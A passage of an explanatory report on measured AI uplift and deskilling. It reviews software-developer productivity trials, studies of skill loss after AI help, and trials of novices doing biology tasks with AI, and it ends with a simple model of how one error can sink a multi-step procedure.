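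Checking AI-written work may also take up other people's time. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that after companies introduced AI coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the average time to review a change and merge it into the product rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the share of changes that reviewers asked to have corrected nearly doubled. The researchers found no statistically clear rise in completed software. The companies chose when to adopt AI, so other changes may explain part of the pattern. Still, a developer at such a company could be right that she writes code faster, even if her team finishes no more work.

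### METR's second experiment

METR warned that better tools might reverse its result, and in August 2025 it began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one. The developers again submitted their own tasks, more than 800 of them, and the researchers again randomly chose which ones allowed AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable and that the researchers would have to change their method.

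The trial needed developers who would do half of their work without AI, and by then many refused. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. If a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them without affecting the rest, it saves her 20% of her time. But if she holds back those four, the trial will measure no saving.

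Other problems made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
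| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish that AI made developers faster. But they exclude a slowdown as large as 19% on the tasks developers submitted. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates probably understate the gain, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

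Developers may have become better at predicting where AI helps. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If people can tell which tasks suit AI, they can avoid some of the loss seen in the first trial.

The first trial is a reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much faster they have become, though these are easier to collect than trial results. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median reported gain in speed was threefold. METR doubts that the gains were that large, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

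Another of METR's options was to give everyone the same task, so that nobody could hold back tasks that suit AI. A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this by having participants spend eight hours speeding up a program. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone used one of the two models, so the pilot measures the gain from a better AI and can't show whether either model beats working without AI.

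### Novices, people with some training and experts

In all three radiology comparisons, the least experienced people followed wrong advice most. Whether they end up worse off depends largely on whether they have to judge the advice themselves. *Verified, not generated* (2026) notes that weaker workers have gained most where the AI was reliable at the task or supplied the expertise they lacked. Inexperienced online sales agents, for example, gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. In studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves what to accept, as the Kenyan owners did. But the novices in the biology test still scored higher with a model than without one.

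The three-user example suggests that people with some training are most at risk, but none of these studies shows them losing more than the least experienced group. Moderately experienced mammogram readers lost nearly as much as the least experienced, but in the aneurysm study, moderately experienced readers lost about 13 points while inexperienced readers lost 40. This may be because the studies did not include true beginners. The results also differ on how much training protects people. Trainees who had finished a period in breast imaging resisted misleading estimates, while radiologists with 13 months of mammography experience got only a quarter of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

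Experts reject more bad advice, but they can still lose accuracy, as the very experienced radiologists probably did on images with wrong suggestions. They can also lose time, although the evidence for that is specific to one setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), 96 Google engineers were given the same complex task. Those with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error, and engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI. METR's developers, by contrast, were working on projects they had known for years. Knowing the particular project well may therefore matter more than being a good programmer, because developers who know a project work quickly alone and the AI lacks much of what they know.

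In some fields, skill in using AI may matter more than expertise. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in questioning the model, filtering its answers and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. The participants were the equivalent of workers early in their careers, so their knowledge may have varied too little to matter. This skill may also be hard to teach, since the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still scored about 14 points lower when its advice contained errors.

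## Worse performance after the help is withdrawn

AI can also make people worse off even when all its answers are right. The formula for following advice treats *h*, the user's accuracy without AI, as fixed. But people build and keep skills by using them, and someone who asks an AI for the answer gets less practice. If she later has to work without the AI, she may do worse than if she had never had it.

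*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the "skilling effect" as the difference between the quality of people's unaided decisions after a period of help from an algorithm and what that quality would have been without the help. A negative effect is deskilling, which can happen to learners as well as experts, even if the learners improve. For example, if a learner's unaided score rises from 50% to 60% while she practises with AI, but ordinary practice would have taken her to 70%, the skilling effect is minus ten percentage points.

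A person who receives an answer doesn't have to attempt the problem, so she misses the practice of finding and fixing her own mistakes. She may also become less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons: instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder by comparison, and people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can.

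### Taking the assistant away without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in the United States. About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the right answer with a one-word request. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone. Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong and could skip any problem without penalty.

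| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved alone, after AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Uplift ratio U | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Skipped, after AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left the control group stronger. In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone a screening pretest before the AI appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically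 significant (p = 0.019), so six points is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

Giving up accounts for at most about half of the loss. In the first experiment, for example, the AI group skipped 9 more problems per hundred than the control group and solved 17 fewer. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so skipping is a fair measure of willingness to keep trying, but people might persist longer when a job or a grade is at stake.

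In the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who asked for answers did 12 points worse. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the control group, although neither group had any help, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers. All the groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and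 could not have shown small differences between them.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later performance seemed to depend more on how much of the reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked.

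### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less with AI help on a task closer to ordinary work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sponsored the research through a fellowship programme, according to DevClass (2026). The researchers recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python every week for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Half of the engineers had an AI assistant while building the features, and it could write the correct code on request.

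According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

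The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Engineers without AI ran into more errors as they worked, including errors involving the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the engineers to debug. The scores fit this explanation, but the trial did not test it by varying how many errors people met.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and they averaged under 40% on the quiz. Four of them handed over the whole task and finished fastest, while another four repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code and were slow. Twelve others asked for explanations or only about concepts, and they averaged 65% or more. Seven of these wrote their own code and asked only conceptual questions, and as a group they were faster than everyone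 except the people who delegated everything. These groups are very small and the engineers chose their own methods, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

An earlier experiment with beginners suggests that some practice without AI can prevent the loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices could use a code generator to write programs but had to modify programs by hand. They did as well on an immediate test and a later one as novices who never had the generator. The engineers in the Trio trial were not required to do comparable work by hand. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which write and run code with less involvement from the user than a chatbot in a sidebar.

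### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

The largest school trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at one Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it ran in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions for students in the ninth to eleventh grades.

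Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with instructions designed to protect learning. A control group used neither. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. Once students lost access to the AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. The GPT Tutor students largely avoided this loss.

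Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both tools were a great success. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* reports that students with AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. However, the study tested the students and the researchers' tutor in only one school and one subject, and four sessions can't show the effects over years of schooling.

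### Endoscopists before and after AI

Those experiments concern people learning something new or practising a basic skill. The main evidence that experts can lose a skill they have used for decades comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

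Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

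The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so other changes that winter could explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many procedures in the second period. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the study has no data on how long they took.

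*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats another criticism, that two related measures did not fall significantly. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same relative drop as in the main measure. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, did not change, but doctors found so few that the data could not rule out a drop of a fifth.

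Better evidence points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

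| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group clearly lost or gained skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade after the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, since the AI did not raise their detection rate and they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so improvement over the two years could have hidden a loss. The Polish and Norwegian teams also counted different things, and many of the extra growths found with such software are very small ones that the Norwegian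 measure leaves out.

### Whether the loss matters

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is much weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, and the researchers don't know whether the loss would last for hours or days. The Trio quiz also came straight after the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that ran for weeks. People's accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined, but the study had no comparison group without AI.

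Some trials find no loss even in the short term. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education who had used AI did slightly better afterwards than those who had worked without it. But participants only answered questions about the task they had just finished. They didn't have to do a new task alone, which is when the losses appeared in the fractions experiments.

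People raised similar worries about calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled research on earlier technologies mostly goes against the fear of deskilling. Liu and colleagues reply that chatbots can answer almost anything, and that fractions and reading are foundations for later skills such as algebra. The reply is strongest for children, who still have to build those skills. For adults, a more important difference is that a calculator gets the arithmetic right, so its user needs to know which sum to do but doesn't have to check the result.

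If an AI were always available and always right, losing the skill it replaced would cost a user little. The cost appears when she has to find its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 85% of questions, and a user accepts its right advice 90% of the time. Over a year of relying on it, her accuracy alone falls from 70% to 60%, and she becomes more willing to accept wrong advice because she is worse at recognising it. These figures are invented, and the results follow from the formula for *r* and *s*:

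| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (h) | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted (s) | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers where the AI is wrong | 35% | 12% |
| Overall accuracy with the AI | 87.7% | 83.4% |
| Measured uplift | +17.7 points | +23.4 points |

She does worse with the AI than she did a year earlier, but her work without it has declined even more, so her uplift has grown. A trial comparing her work with and without AI at the end of the year would make it seem that the tool had become more useful to her.

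Something like this may have happened in Poland. Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. The rate was about three points higher with AI than without it, but still lower than before the software arrived. That drop could be chance, and the study's other weaknesses apply to it too. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of such software because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

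The Trio trial found the largest gap in debugging, the skill that programmers need to catch an AI's errors. Reviewing AI-written code may not make up for the practice they miss, since the engineers who used the assistant to check and repair their code learned little. Unaided skill also matters wherever the AI can't do the work itself, for example when a novice's laboratory procedure fails and she has to find out why.

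## Trials of novices doing biology with AI

A novice who follows AI advice in a laboratory has to understand it, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what leading AI models can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 novices with AI in the trial completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

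### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The warm-up task was measuring out very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into larger constructs, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the core tasks model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used safe substitutes and kept the tasks separate.

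The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants received no protocols and no training except in safety, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

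The control group's computers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Only four control participants reported using AI for help, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

### Four successes against five

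The table shows how many people in each group succeeded at each task. The risk ratio is the uplift ratio U under another name.

| Task | Without AI (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
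| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The ratio of 0.79 on the core tasks is weak evidence of negative uplift, because the interval includes both a three-quarters drop in the success rate with AI and more than a doubling. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more would have raised it to 1.18.

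Hong and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Its p-value was 0.76, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time. The same test in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.49, so the data contain no real evidence of harm either. With five successes in the control group, a test for harm would have reached the usual 5% threshold only if nobody in the AI group had finished.

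The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the control group finished, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the usual approximation, it would have needed about 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting that gain. A test for harm would have needed about 740 per group to have the same chance of detecting an AI that halved the success rate.

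The result is still evidence against a very large benefit, since the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an AI that tripled the odds. In a post published by METR, a co-author of the trial writes that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

### Signs of a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues also measured speed, failed attempts and partial progress, and the AI group mostly did better on these.

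The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among those who succeeded, AI users typically needed three attempts and control participants four. Half of the AI group had succeeded after an estimated 31 days, compared with 45 days for the control group. Overall, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). That result is weaker than it looks, because leaving out people who stopped coming can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

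The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.) The 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, and the same people worked on every task. But if the AI's errors had been holding novices back overall, the AI group should have fallen behind at more than one step.

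Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. It assumes the AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the results for one task influence the estimates for the others. The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because the AI group did better on most individual tasks. For a typical task of this kind outside the trial, it predicts a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

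The model gives about an 85% probability that AI would raise success on such a task, and about 15% that it would not. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the results they had planned to report. It also depends on how well success at growing cells, for example, predicts success at assembling DNA, and AI seems to have helped much more with one than the other.

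### Where the models misled novices

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models. Helping with DNA assembly was harder because the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, which they often got wrong.

AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Their faster decisions probably put them at little disadvantage, because the control group also struggled to find the right materials.

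There are signs that the errors did more damage later in the task. Of the 22 people in the AI group who made at least one acceptable construct, 12 (55%) went on to make both without errors, compared with 14 of 18 (78%) in the control group. The gap could easily be due to chance. The AI may also have helped weaker participants make the first construct, which would lower the share who finished even if it gave no bad advice.

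This task probably also explains why the AI group's other gains did not carry over to the core sequence. Fourteen AI users produced the virus, but ten of them failed another core task, compared with four of the nine people who produced it in the control group. People had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the task they failed was presumably assembling DNA. The AI seems to have helped more people produce the virus, but many of them still failed at DNA assembly, where its advice was worst.

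### How participants used the models

Participants sent the AI an average of 23 prompts a day. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

Heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success. The researchers tested this only for the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. Participants whose use was one standard deviation above average had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with either a sizeable benefit or a loss. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying may have asked for more help, which could hide a real benefit.

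Ability predicted success more clearly. Across both groups, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. If success at each of the three core tasks had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1% of the control group would have finished all three, but 6.6% did.

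Between the second week and the eighth, AI users lowered their ratings of how much the models had helped them, while control participants became more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limits of the models rather than the difficulty of the work. The experienced programmers in the early-2025 software trial, by contrast, overestimated how much AI helped them. The models' errors at least partly justified the drop in confidence among AI users in the biology trial, but the evidence suggests that AI still helped these novices a little.

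Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because votes for AI could be split among several models. AI users also spent more time with the models than with any single website. Still, people who could ask a leading model anything often preferred videos of someone doing the work.

Hong and colleagues did not report how often the models gave wrong advice overall, or how often participants followed it. Without those counts, nobody can estimate *r* and *s* (the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice) from this trial. In a post for METR, the co-author explains that such counts are difficult to make because somebody has to go through hundreds of pages of conversation to find the AI's errors.

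### Biology questions on a computer

The results are very different when novices answer questions instead of doing laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests for AI models), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest one. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the novices with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio.

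Novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it on a test of troubleshooting in virology, and 10.4% and 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts took. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

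Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Working with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

On the first two tests, novices would have scored much higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged. Many did not trust the models enough to do that. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its output at some point, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. This fits the formula for advice, because novices who are right only 5% of the time without AI almost never have a correct answer that the model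 could lead them to abandon.

The exception on Humanity's Last Exam shows that people can improve on what a model does alone. The models answered each question in one attempt, while novices could spend up to four hours asking follow-up questions and comparing several models. But some participants found a few of the questions online, which may have raised their scores.

### The one test where the AI group scored lower

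AI users scored below the control group on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long six-part virology exercise. They averaged 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, a ratio of 0.92. They did better on one part and worse on three, and their scores fell slightly as the exercise went on. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and only about 15 people took part.

The researchers think the AI had little to add because they had given every participant the scientific paper on which the exercise was based. The control group could get more than half of the marks by reading it carefully. The models did not receive the paper automatically and had to find suitable sources themselves. If this explanation is right, having the paper reduced what participants could gain from the AI and increased what they could lose by following its mistakes, as with the intermediate user in the three-user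 example.

The exercise is weak evidence for this because the instructions to participants left out a section that the marking scheme required, so the researchers had to mark one part on fewer criteria. But it is worth testing again, because many real novices will have a textbook or published method at hand while they ask an AI for help.

The wider study is also a limited measure of uplift. Only ten people answered the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants, who could program, took the coding tasks and the virology exercise, usually one task each. The estimate is therefore based on many answers from a few people, who may not be typical of novices.

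### A small laboratory pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Five of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

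On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five in the control group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time. Most of the failures came on the second day, which three of the five AI users completed, compared with one of the four control participants who reached it.

After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four of five. The paper gives the control group's total as three of five, but its description of the attempts adds up to two.

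Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. This made the pilot safer and let the researchers see more of each person's work, but it meant the success rates didn't show what novices could do without expert help. It may also have hidden some of the harm from bad advice, since experts could correct participants whom the AI had misled.

The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the AI. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could take in speech and video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers reported that o1, in its longer research mode, seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

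A user who is told to press a red button that isn't there can see that the advice is wrong before she acts on it. But a wrong DNA sequence looks just like a right one to a novice, so she may find out only after she has ordered the materials, done the work and received the test results. The time and materials an error wastes can therefore depend on how soon the user can discover it.

### Why the results differ

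Differences between the models probably don't explain why AI helped so much more with questions than with laboratory work, since the Active Site trial and the question study both used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals probably don't explain it either, since Active Site's models had no safety classifiers and about 90% of AI users in the question study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

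Part of the difference comes from the tests. On several question sets, participants scored only if they judged every one of four to ten statements correctly. Random guessing would succeed between once in 16 and once in 1,024 attempts, so novices without AI scored close to zero and had a lot of room to improve. In the laboratory, 55% of the control group grew cells, so even a perfect AI could not have doubled the success rate. The odds ratio is less affected by this limit, but for growing cells it was about 1.8, still well below 4.16.

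Experts who write test questions also decide which details matter and describe them in technical language, so a novice can copy the whole question into the chatbot. In a laboratory, she has to notice that something looks wrong, decide that it matters and describe it herself. Members of the public had the same difficulty in the British medical trial, where they left out symptoms that the chatbots needed. Photographs might have helped the laboratory novices, but 40% of Active Site's AI users never uploaded one.

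Hong and colleagues also suggest that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn more easily from a demonstration than from text. The popularity of YouTube supports this, but the results for individual tasks fit it less well. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Instead, more than half the control group succeeded, and the AI group did better still. The AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where an important part of the task was choosing the right sequences and materials. That choice depends on information rather than tacit knowledge, and the models gave people the wrong information.

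In the trial, models with strong scores on biology tests gave poor advice on a problem that required exact sequences, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. A model with better tools for analysing DNA might give better advice on such problems without improving anyone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors of this kind.

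Feedback also differed. Participants in the question study moved on without being told whether an answer was right. In the laboratory, participants saw cells die and constructs fail their tests, and they could try again. Feedback can make people warier of a bad adviser, and the AI users' falling confidence suggests that this happened to some of them. But it also helps the control group learn from its mistakes, which reduces the AI's advantage. A failed experiment shows that something went wrong, but the novice still has to work out whether the cause was the AI's advice or her own technique.

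The main result of the Active Site trial depended on completing three difficult tasks, whereas each question could earn marks by itself. If one difficult task stops nearly everyone, small gains on most tasks can disappear from the final result. Similarly, a single fatal error in a written plan for dangerous work can outweigh improvements everywhere else in the plan.

### What a repeat would need to measure

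Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models and users change, but gives no date. No results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seem to be public, so the existing figures describe models that are more than a year old. The co-author writing for METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four leading models were released during its eight weeks in the laboratory.

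He thinks trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well and other companies may build better tools around the same models. Hong and colleagues suggest giving novices more training in using the models, which would test whether poor use of AI held them back. However, a course on prompting did not help the consultants with the task GPT-4 got wrong.

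A repeat could also test for harm directly, with a two-sided test and an intermediate outcome that about half of the control group can reach. Researchers could then review the advice AI users received before each failed attempt and check whether control participants avoided the same errors.

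## How one error can defeat a long procedure

When every step of a procedure has to be right, the chance of completing it falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a person has the same chance *p* of getting each of *n* steps right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. Then:

chance of getting every step right = pⁿ

| Chance at each step | 5 steps | 18 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
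| 80% | 33% | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 40% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 61% |

If an AI halves someone's error rate from 20% to 10% per step, her chance of completing 18 steps rises from 1.8% to 15%. She is eight times as likely to finish, but still fails 85% of the time. In a trial with ten such people in each group, the most likely result would be no successes without the AI and one with it.

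An AI can also help with most steps and still make a person less likely to finish. Suppose she has a 90% chance of getting each of 18 steps right alone. The AI raises this to 95% on 17 of them, but it makes a confident error on the other, which lowers her chance there to 30%. With its help she gets 16.45 steps right on average instead of 16.2, so a test with one mark per step would show a small gain. But her chance of getting all 18 right falls from 15% to 12.5%, an uplift ratio of 0.84.

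The ratio for the whole procedure is the product of the ratios at each step. In this example, the 17 small gains together multiply her chance by 2.5, and the one bad step divides it by three. The Active Site laboratory trial may be a mild case of this, since the AI group was ahead on most tasks but not on the one where the models' advice was worst.

### Anthropic's protocol trial

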